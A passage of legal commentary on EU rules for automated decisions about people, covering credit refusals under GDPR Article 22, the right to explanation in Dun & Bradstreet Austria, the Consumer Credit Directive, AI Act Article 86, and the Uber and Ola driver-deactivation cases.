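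Consent must be freely given, and this is the hardest requirement to meet. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, courts and authorities must take utmost account of whether a company makes a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract doesn't need. iff considers consent questionable in financial services because lenders have more power than borrowers, the algorithms are opaque, and applicants often have no real alternative to an automated decision. The opacity also makes informed consent harder.

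In *Meta*, the Court held that a company's dominant position does not rule out valid consent but is an important factor in assessing it. Users must be able to refuse consent to particular processing without giving up the whole service, and the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, for an appropriate fee if necessary.

If an online lender's form cannot be submitted without ticking the consent box, anyone who needs the loan will tick it, and the consent is probably invalid. Consent is much more likely to be valid if the lender offers a choice between an answer from software within a minute and an answer from an employee within three working days, at the same interest rate, because an applicant who says no to the software only has to wait. If the lender charged €100 extra for the employee's answer, it would have to explain why that was appropriate for perhaps 15 minutes' work.

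But the second lender has weakened its case under the contract exception by proving that it can decide without relying on software alone. The first can at least argue that automation is necessary because it has no staff to read applications. The facts that support one exception tend to undermine the other, so a lender that claims both in its privacy notice as a precaution may not have a good argument for either.

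### The safeguards and the German fines

A lender relying on either exception must give the applicant the safeguards in Article 22(3). According to iff, Germany's data protection authorities said in May 2023 that this means bank staff must be able to review and understand an automated credit decision and, where necessary, change it. An employee who can only run the program again, or read out its result, does not meet that standard.

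An applicant also needs to know why the software refused credit, since it is hard to contest undisclosed reasons. Two German authorities have fined financial companies for not explaining such refusals.

In the Berlin case, a bank's software refused a customer's credit card application on the basis of preset criteria and outside data, although, according to the database Enforcement Tracker, he had a good credit history and a high income. When he asked for the reasons, the bank would give only general information. BlnBDI (2024), the Berlin data protection authority, confirmed that it had fined the bank €300,000 for failing in its transparency duties. That was more than half of the €549,410 in fines it imposed on private bodies in 2023. The authority did not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker lists it as Deutsche Kreditbank and dates the fine to 31 May 2023. "Those affected must be able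 to understand the automated decision," the commissioner, Meike Kamp, said in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*.

According to iff, the bank had breached the general principle of transparency in Article 5(1)(a), the right in Article 15(1)(h) to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and the safeguards in Article 22(3). Article 22 does not list an explanation among those safeguards, but the authority apparently accepted that withholding the reasons for the refusal had made it harder for the customer to contest it.

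In Hamburg, a company automatically refused card applications from several customers with good credit and did not give them enough information when they asked why. According to the *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by the city's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, the authority fined the company €492,000, out of about €775,000 in fines it had imposed so far that year. It reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its procedures, and the company accepted the fine. The statement does not cite articles by number, but it describes the duty in Article 15(1)(h) to give meaningful information about the logic involved.

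Neither authority announced a finding that the company had no right to automate the refusals. In the Berlin case, the breach of Article 22(3) implies that the contract or consent exception applied, since that paragraph covers only those two. A failure to explain is much easier to prove than a lack of necessity. The authority can read the company's reply to the customer, but to test necessity it would have to examine how many applications the company receives, how many people it employs and what alternatives it had. A lender could comply with both rulings by giving customers better explanations, without changing its software.

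### Human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive

Directive (EU) 2023/2225 has given people who apply for consumer credit a second source of rights since 20 November 2026. It covers most non-mortgage consumer loans and credit cards up to €100,000, and many "buy now, pay later" offers. Under Article 18(8), in the text published by the Council of the EU, a consumer can obtain human intervention from the lender whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data".

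The directive omits the word "solely", on which Article 22 depends. An applicant has the same rights regardless of how closely, if at all, an employee reviewed the file, so long as software played some part in the assessment. A lender therefore gains nothing under the directive by having someone approve the software's result. The applicant doesn't have to prove a significant effect either. Read literally, the right also covers people whose applications succeed, such as a borrower who gets a smaller loan than she wanted.

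The directive defines human intervention as three rights. The consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a point of view and request a review of the assessment and the loan decision. The right to an explanation is in the binding text, not just in a recital. iff expects the courts' rulings on explanations under the GDPR to apply to this right too.

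After refusing credit, a lender must inform the applicant without delay, say that the assessment was based on automated processing if it was, and explain how to get a human assessment and contest the decision. If the refusal was based on an entry in a credit database, the lender must also tell the applicant, free of charge, which database it used, the result of the search and the types of data it took into account. The directive also bars lenders from using special categories of data or social networks to assess creditworthiness, and from relying only on a person's credit history.

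Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, sees merit in these rights but doubts that they will have much effect. The text gives grounds for doubt, since Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not specify how senior or independent the reviewer must be. According to Recital 56, a review need not lead to a loan. The directive also does not prohibit automated refusals, so an applicant who objects to the automation itself still has to use Article 22.

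The reviewer's freedom is limited too. Under Article 18(6), a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. A reviewer who feels sorry for an applicant therefore cannot overrule a negative result without first finding something wrong or missing in the assessment.

The rights also depend on national law. Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the first date, and on 1 October it sent 16 of them a formal opinion, the last step before it can take them to court, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). The 16 include France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. They had two months to reply, and the Commission can now ask the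 Court of Justice to fine those that have still not complied.

Germany and Austria received the first letter but not the second. Germany passed its law in the spring, and Austria has a new consumer credit act, which the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) criticised for its bureaucratic costs. The Commission faulted the 16 for not reporting full transposition, so some may already have parts of the directive in force. Where a country has no rule on human intervention, an applicant generally cannot invoke the directive against a private bank, because directives bind states. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but Article 22 may be the applicant's only basis for demanding human intervention.

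### What a refused applicant can do

Suppose the woman from the online loan example applies in December 2026, in a country that has transposed the directive. The lender's software requires her to have at least €200 a month left after expenses. She earns €2,400 after tax. The software deducts €900 for rent, €900 for living costs, €320 for a car loan and €150 for the new loan. This leaves €130, so the software refuses her.

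The message she receives should tell her that the lender assessed her automatically and how she can reach a person. If the refusal resulted from a database search, it should also name the database. She writes back and asks for an explanation under the directive. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, she also asks for the data the lender holds about her and the logic of the decision. The GDPR gives the lender one month to answer, or up to three for complex requests. She can also ask which exception the lender relies on, since it must be able to prove that one applies.

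The explanation shows her the €320 for the car loan, which she repaid in September but the database still lists. She asks the database's operator to correct the entry and sends the lender the bank's confirmation that she has paid. An employee must now look at the assessment again. Without the car loan she has €450 left over, well above the limit, so the assessment no longer prevents the lender from granting the credit. The lender may still refuse, because even a positive assessment does not oblige it to lend.

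A human review is less likely to help an applicant if all the figures are right and the software refused her because people like her often default. She can tell the employee reviewing the refusal about a new job or a lower rent, and the employee must be able to take that into account. If she has nothing to add, the review will probably end with the same answer.

If the lender ignores her or sends a standard letter, she can complain to the data protection authority, as the customer in Berlin did. She can argue that the lender failed to provide the safeguards in Article 22(3) and that it had no valid exception. The authority can order the lender to comply and fine it, but she receives none of the fine. For compensation, she has to go to court and prove that the breach caused her damage, which is difficult if a proper review might also have ended in a refusal.

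## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: the explanation a person is owed

The woman with the paid-off car loan could correct the lender's mistake only because its explanation showed her the outdated entry. For solely automated decisions, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" around the time it obtains their data, whether from them or from somebody else. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask for the same information later, including after a refusal. The GDPR does not define "meaningful" or "logic", but the Court of Justice interpreted both words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which began with a phone contract.

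### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, known as CK, on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the check. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

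In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had breached Article 15(1)(h), because CK could not tell from this answer how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but D&B told her nothing more. CK then asked the city of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, to make the company comply. The city refused because it thought D&B had already given her enough information, so she challenged the refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court.

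That court appointed an expert to help work out what D&B had to hand over. The expert thought CK needed at least the data D&B had used about her, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check D&B's answer, the expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

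There was good reason to want a check, because the score D&B sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. Even a perfectly clear explanation of that score would not have helped her understand why the operator turned her down.

### What the controller must explain

The Court of Justice started with the wording, which differs between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the German word and the English "meaningful" can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles, and the Court combined them. A person can require the controller to explain the "procedure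 and principles actually applied" to her data in reaching the result. The explanation must be brief, clear, and easy to obtain and understand.

The Court gave more weight to the purpose of the right. It said that people need this information mainly to use the safeguards in Article 22(3), and that they cannot effectively comment on or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The Court cited recital 71 in support and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

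A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but it must explain the decision so that the person understands which of her data it used, however complicated the calculation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the controller used them. The corresponding paragraph in the English text of the judgment omits this, but a controller could hardly explain a procedure without saying how it used the data.

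For profiling like D&B's, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item. CK can see her own data under the general right of access, but the formula is no longer part of the minimum she must be given. The Vienna court has to decide how much of the rest of the list she needs. D&B must also give her the profile it supplied to the operator and explain why it differed from the score it sent her.

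An explanation helps a person make use of human intervention. Without one, CK can only protest that she always pays her bills, which gives the employee reviewing the refusal nothing specific to look into. She can send the receipt if she knows that the software counted an unpaid bill against her.

### A refusal explained badly and well

Suppose that a phone company scores applicants itself, on a scale of 100 points, and its software refuses anyone below 60. A man with 48 points asks why it refused him. The company writes:

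> We calculated your creditworthiness using a recognised statistical procedure. It gives equal weight to several factors, which may include your age, address and payment behaviour. Your result did not meet our requirements. Our formula is a trade secret, so we cannot give you further details.

This fails the test. The man cannot tell which data the company used or what lowered his score, and the company has no right to settle the question of secrecy itself. Enclosing the formula would not have helped. Now suppose it writes this instead:

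> Our software refused your application because you scored 48 points and we require 60. You received 10 of 40 points for payment history, because a credit agency lists a €180 electricity bill from 2024 as unpaid. You received 4 of 20 points for four months at your current address, 18 of 20 for having had a bank account for nine years, and 16 of 20 because you applied for credit twice in the past year. If the agency had listed the bill as paid, you would have scored 63 and we would have accepted you. Two years at your address would have brought you to 58, which is still too low. If any of this is wrong or incomplete, you can write to us and an employee will review the decision.

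This explanation should be sufficient. The man can compare each entry with his own papers, and if he has paid the bill, the employee has a specific question to answer. The letter does not reveal how the company derived the points from earlier customers' behaviour, which is probably what the company most wants to hide from competitors.

The company still chooses which changes to mention. If it had discussed only his address, the man might have waited two years and failed again. The Court gave no guidance on which changes a controller must show, although some are far more revealing than others. A man in Finland whose loan application was automatically rejected found out that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

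A clear letter can also be false. The man can add up his points, but he cannot see whether the software used them. The controller must explain what it "actually applied", so an invented explanation breaches the GDPR. But the Court did not give CK a direct right to the other people's scores that the expert wanted in order to check hers. If D&B believes those data are protected, it must submit them to the authority or a court.

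### Trade secrets

The same procedure applies to trade secrets. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. Secrecy can limit what a person learns but cannot justify refusing all information. A controller that claims a secret must therefore submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

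*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer-law blog, called this a first step, since consumers still cannot obtain the protected details directly. Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, doubted that overburdened authorities and courts could examine large numbers of requests, and feared that companies would use the procedure to stall until only the most patient people got an answer. CK's case supports him, because she won in 2019 and was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice decided in 2025.

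Still, an explanation like the second letter would rarely contain much that needs protecting. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advised companies to prepare a simple explanation so that they would not have to disclose technical information to an authority. This gives companies a reason to explain themselves, but also a reason to leave out detail. LG Bayreuth, however, required a credit agency to say which data affect a score, how, and with what weight, and found that trade secrecy did not prevent this.

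Some companies object instead that customers would use an explanation to cheat. Metikoš reports that the Dutch bank Bunq won a case in The Hague in 2024 by arguing that people could use the information to evade its fraud detection. For a fraud model, this is a stronger argument than trade secrecy. It is a weak one for an ordinary credit score, because an applicant who pays an old bill to improve his score has done what the lender wants.

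### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a specific decision. People had only what they called a "right to be informed", which let them learn how a system worked in general but not why it had refused them. Articles 13 and 14 usually apply before a decision is made, so the information they require can only be general. Wachter and her colleagues argued that Article 15 must mean the same thing because it uses the same words. An earlier draft of the regulation had included a right to explanation, and they thought lawmakers had deliberately left it out of the final articles.

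Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. They wanted courts to read this right functionally, so that a person receives at least enough information to exercise her other rights. The distinction between system and decision is also less sharp than it appears. If the phone company publishes its whole points table, the man can work out his own 48 points, so a general description of the system also explains his particular decision.

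The Court of Justice's view was much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. It agreed that Articles 13, 14 and 15 form a whole, but did not infer that Article 15 covers only general information, and it did not discuss the earlier draft. Metikoš considers the view of Wachter and her co-authors refuted, because the Court expressly required controllers to explain the result of a decision. That conclusion seems right for solely automated decisions.

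The judgment leaves open how much technical detail a person can get. Metikoš objects that the Court denied people access to formulas and algorithms, although a computer scientist could use them to criticise a system more thoroughly than its customers can. But the Court held that a formula on its own is not an adequate explanation, which does not quite mean that a controller may always withhold it from someone who has an expert to read it.

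It is also unclear whether the right to an explanation extends beyond solely automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decisions under Article 22 and requires information about the logic "at least in those cases". That wording could allow for other cases, but Metikoš notes that the Amsterdam court of appeal confined the right to decisions under Article 22. On that reading, a company no longer owes this explanation if an employee plays a meaningful part in its refusals.

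### How the Austrian authority and courts applied the judgment

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association that represents credit agencies. The authority warned that a blanket description of scoring would probably not be enough and that an answer had to address the individual's case. Companies would have to show the authority any material they claimed was secret, and it could fine those that did not cooperate.

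The Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment in a separate case on 28 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. A credit agency had answered a request in 2018 with three pages and denied making automated decisions. It emerged only during the court proceedings that the agency had sent companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018, both indicating "very good creditworthiness". The agency claimed trade secrecy but never specified or submitted the secrets, despite the court's repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring.

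Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can demand an explanation. The case concerned a man whose score a mail-order retailer had looked up in 2019. The lower court found that a poor score could lead the retailer to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and held that this possibility was enough to entitle him to an explanation. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because nobody had established that the retailer made such a decision about this man, or how it affected him.

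This fits the wording of Article 22, but it is awkward for the man, because people often ask for an explanation to find out whether a score has counted against them. He can ask the retailer what it decided, and should do so soon, because it may not keep records of a refused payment method for long. The complainant in the May 2025 case might also have struggled to meet this standard, having received two very good scores.

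### The Dutch draft guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, published draft guidelines on explanations on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation. A general explanation covers the categories of data the organisation may use and the overall weight of each factor, and people should receive it without asking, usually before the decision. A specific explanation, which the organisation provides on request, covers the person's own data, the weight of each factor in that decision, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data led to the outcome. The AP thus asks for both kinds of explanation that Wachter and her co-authors had distinguished.

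General explanations matter because many people do not know what they can ask for. In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land.

The AP recommends a short overview with further detail a click away. It also cites an Amsterdam ruling against words such as "may" and "possibly". Its example of a bad explanation is that the applicant "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". In its improved version, the most important factor in the refusal is given as the loan amount. That is easier to understand, but the applicant still does not know how much less to ask for, so this version would probably need the further detail to satisfy the Court's test.

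Complex models are harder to explain. A company can use software such as SHAP or LIME to estimate how much each factor contributed to a result, or calculate counterfactuals. The AP cites research that found none of these techniques complete enough for a person to check the decision. The AP sees no adequate technique for the most opaque models. It expects organisations to establish whether they can explain a model's decisions before they deploy it. Because the Court ruled out complexity as an excuse, a company that cannot explain a model should not let it refuse people on its own.

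A company also cannot rely on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to explain a decision the model made. If such a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, the multiplication justifies the answer but does not describe how the model produced it. A bank's chatbot could likewise give a plausible reason for a refusal when the actual cause was unrelated.

The draft does not bind courts. The AP planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to the CPDP conference programme *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

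### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers some decisions that fall outside Article 22. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right extends to decisions in which a human took part, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out.

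Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. If an employee at the operator had made a real decision about CK with the help of such a system, Article 86 could therefore entitle her to an explanation that Article 15(1)(h) might not. Article 86 adds nothing where other EU law already provides the same right, and it does not cover software too simple to count as AI, such as a basic points table. Metikoš also fears that courts will interpret it as narrowly as he thinks the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR.

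Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general application date. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date did not change.

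A lender could reply that the rules defining a high-risk system are in Section 1 of Chapter III of the AI Act, and that no system can be high-risk before those rules apply. If a court agreed, nobody could use Article 86 of the Act until December 2027. Until then, someone refused credit has a safer claim to an explanation under the GDPR, or under the Consumer Credit Directive where national law has implemented it.

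## Uber and Ola: software that suspends drivers

When a ride-hailing company blocks a driver's account, the driver earns nothing through its app. Drivers who challenge a block under Article 22 therefore have little trouble proving a significant effect, and the disputes have mostly been about whether a human took a real part in the decision. The main proceedings have been in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal rejected Uber's evidence of human review in a case brought by drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for leaving some suspensions to software.

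### The district court accepts Uber's account

The drivers sued Uber and Ola, a competitor whose parent company is in Bangalore, for fuller access to their personal data. They also wanted to know how the companies' software made decisions about them. All the drivers worked in Britain, except one in Portugal. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had just won a case against Uber in the UK Supreme Court, led the action, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021). The Amsterdam district court ruled on three linked cases in March 2021.

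One of them concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated because it believed they had committed fraud. Uber denied that software had made these decisions. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, gives Uber's account, in which software flags possible fraud to a specialised team. The team investigates the facts, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and confirms or rules out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* identifies the team as Uber's operational risk team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Two of its members had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone.

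On paper this is a strong safeguard, because either employee can save the driver's account by disagreeing, while a bank clerk who handles refusals alone has nobody to check the result. The district court accepted Uber's description of its procedure and held that the decisions had followed meaningful human involvement, so Article 22 did not apply. But such a description can be accurate without showing how long the two employees spent on a case or how often they disagreed with the software.

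In a second case, drivers asked about the system that matches them with passengers. The district court accepted that automated matching had some influence on the drivers, but did not consider it a significant effect.

Drivers did better against Ola, which automatically deducted money from their earnings for rides it considered invalid. The district court found that no human took part in these deductions and ordered Ola to explain the logic behind them. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, knew of no earlier case anywhere in which a court found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

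The same court had already ordered Uber to reinstate drivers in a separate case. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) gives the date as 14 April 2021, but Zwenneblog (2022), which reproduces a Dutch law professor's slides, dates the judgment 24 February. The court annulled the deactivations as solely automated decisions, gave Uber a week to undo them, and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs. It was a default judgment because Uber had offered no defence. The drivers got a better result than those in the March cases, but the ruling does not show what evidence of human review would have been enough, because the court had none to assess.

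### The appeal rulings of 4 April 2023

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal largely reversed the district court. It found that a wide range of Uber's and Ola's decisions were automated decisions under Article 22. These included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores, and deactivating drivers for suspected fraud (Lomas, 2023, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*).

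Uber gave the court of appeal much the same account of its risk team in Krakow, Poland. It said that one or more members had manually investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The court was not persuaded that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in a summary by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

One of the court's reasons was that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and level of knowledge the Krakow employees had, according to TaxiPoint, a trade publication. Another was that nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the deactivation appeal, adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases where the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and then used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

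The two courts considered similar accounts of the same team but disagreed about whether Uber had to support its account with evidence. The court of appeal's approach suits this kind of dispute better. A driver in London cannot find out what an employee in Krakow looked at, but Uber can search its own records. The GDPR also requires a controller to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's principles. If a company could escape Article 22 just by describing a careful procedure, a driver would have no practical way to prove that the company's staff had not followed it.

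Uber could fairly object to the weight the court gave to the lack of a conversation. An experienced investigator may be able to recognise a faked trip from location data without calling anyone. The Working Party's guidelines, which Zwenneblog quotes, treat a decision as not solely automated if a person reviews the case and takes other factors into account in making the final decision, and those factors can come from documents. Article 22(3) lists the right to express a point of view among the safeguards for automated decisions, so it would be odd if a human decision fell under Article 22 merely because the person making it had not held a hearing.

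But the court was assessing evidence, and a conversation with the driver would have been a good source of it. A driver may have taken a long route because of a closed road or a passenger's request, and the company's data may not show either. An investigator who never asks the driver will often have only the information that the software used. If Uber had shown that its employees regularly learned such facts in some other way, the missing conversations would have mattered less.

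### Matching, prices and fraud scores

No person approves each match between a driver and a passenger, so human review of matching was not in dispute. The drivers in the second Uber appeal asked about "batched matching", which processes groups of nearby drivers and passengers together, and "upfront pricing", which sets the price before the ride. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on that appeal, they also asked how Uber determined average ratings. Six of them had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud or other harmful activity.

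The court of appeal, unlike the district court, found that matching affects drivers significantly. A single match usually does not, because a driver who misses one €12 fare may get another a few minutes later. But the system matches drivers all day, and if it offers a driver two fewer €12 rides a day than it otherwise would, he loses €5,280 over 220 working days. The court of appeal's view is more convincing for drivers who depend on the app, although this example assumes that the system consistently disadvantages the same driver. If its decisions even out over a month, the effect may be small.

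The Ola appeal covered a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 entry. The court of appeal classed the fraud score as an automated decision, anticipating the SCHUFA judgment by eight months. Its task was easier than the Court of Justice's because Ola both calculated and used the score, so a driver did not have to establish how another company would treat it.

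### What the companies had to disclose

The appeal rulings gave the drivers a right to information about the decisions, which is less than the reinstatement the default judgment had ordered. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), an annotation of all three rulings, notes that the court granted most of what the drivers had requested about how the algorithms worked. The drivers had to receive enough information to understand or challenge a decision. For the deactivations, Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their weighting.

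This was close to the standard that the Court of Justice set in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* almost two years later, but it was more specific about weighting. A driver who learns that Uber considered detours, cancelled trips and customer complaints still doesn't know which to answer first. If he knows that cancelled trips accounted for most of the suspicion, he can look for the messages in which those passengers asked him to cancel.

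According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court held that Uber and Ola could not use trade secrecy to justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithmic decision. As with Bunq's fraud detection, a full explanation could help people avoid detection. The company can reduce this risk by telling a driver which of their own trips looked suspicious and why, without publishing the threshold. These details, which honest drivers need anyway, reveal little to dishonest drivers about trips the software missed.

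Uber did not comply in full. On 5 October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the required information, according to the drivers' union ADCU (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*). That corresponds to 146 days at €4,000 a day. Ekker called Uber's refusal "highly objectionable". The penalty was large for a dispute about two people's data, but it equals about seven minutes of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, so a daily rate of this size puts little pressure on a company that wants to withhold the information.

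### A class action over pay and ride allocation

The foundation WIE International has since begun a class action against Uber in the Netherlands. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ, defines the class as everyone who has driven at least one Uber ride since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. The foundation alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software alone decide which driver gets a ride and how much the driver earns from it. It also objects to Uber's use of drivers' data to train its algorithms. It wants Uber to stop, delete the data used for training, and compensate the drivers.

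The economic consultancy Oxera provisionally estimated for the foundation that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset had come to earn less per hour on balance, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British dataset, it put the share at 66.7% and the average loss at £5,337 a year. The figures come from real rides, but WIE International obtained the data through access requests, and drivers who ask for their data may be unhappier with their pay than others. A court would also have to decide how much of any loss resulted from the automation of pay rather than other causes, such as competition among drivers.

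WIE International says that Uber cannot rely on any of the exceptions in Article 22. Uber can reasonably argue that automated ride allocation is necessary for its contracts with drivers, because passengers expect a car within minutes and employees could not compare thousands of drivers and passengers that quickly. The argument is weaker for pay, because Uber could calculate fares by computer from a published rate per kilometre and minute, without profiling the driver. Under the test in *Meta*, Uber would have to show that this less intrusive method was not workable.

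### The French complaint and the AP's findings

The AP's case against Uber began in France. Uber deactivated driver Brahim Ben Ali's account in 2019, and he then gathered testimony from about 170 others, according to TechRepublic's *Uber Fined $966M*. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain their data from digital platforms, assisted them. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, submitted the complaints of 171 drivers to the French authority, the CNIL. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says that the authority received the collective complaint in 2020 and that the Ligue supplemented it in 2021.

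Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop procedure, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads cross-border cases. The CNIL therefore passed the matter to the AP, but worked with it during the investigation and examined its draft decision. The complaint covered several subjects, which the AP dealt with separately. It fined Uber €10 million on 11 December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million on 22 July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. It issued its decision on automated suspensions on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later.

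The AP did not publish the full decision with its announcement. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a company blog post from early September, said the evidence and the detailed calculation of the fine were still not public. The public account of the AP's reasoning comes from its own statements, summaries by the CNIL and the EDPB, and a report by Reuters, which reviewed the decision.

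Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The fraud signals included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

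| Type of deactivation | The AP's published finding | Uber's response |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | Software decided alone | These suspensions were usually brief |
| Temporary, for low ratings | Software decided alone | No specific response reported; its policies include human review |
| Permanent, for persistently low ratings | Software decided alone in some cases | It never automated permanent deactivation |
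| Permanent, for fraud | None | A human reviewed the case first |

The case the four drivers took to the court of appeal belongs in the last row. The AP's published findings do not cover it, so they neither confirm nor contradict the court's view of the Krakow team. The CNIL describes the decisions the AP examined as involving a "complete absence of human intervention", so the AP could reach its conclusion without deciding how thorough a review has to be. The court of appeal had to assess a review that Uber said had taken place.

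Timing was decisive for the temporary suspensions. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, stress that no human had assessed the case before the deactivation took effect. If the software blocks a driver at 6pm on Friday and an employee restores the account at 10am on Monday, the driver has lost a weekend's income because of a decision in which no human took part, even if the employee examined the file carefully and reached the right answer. The later review counts at best as human intervention on request.

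### Could Uber have relied on an exception?

Article 22 permits some automated decisions, so a finding that software decided alone does not by itself show that Uber broke the law. The AP concluded that Uber had violated the prohibition, which implies that no exception applied, but the published summaries do not explain why.

The contract exception is the most plausible one for a ride-hailing company. Uber could argue that it has to stop suspected fraud immediately to protect passengers' money. If the suspected fraud is a detour, however, Uber could withhold the disputed part of the fare or refund the passenger, and leave the driver's account open until an employee has looked at the trip. Automatic suspension would be easier to justify if the software detected that somebody other than the registered driver was using the account, since the next passenger might be in danger. Even then, Uber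 would owe the driver the safeguards in Article 22(3).

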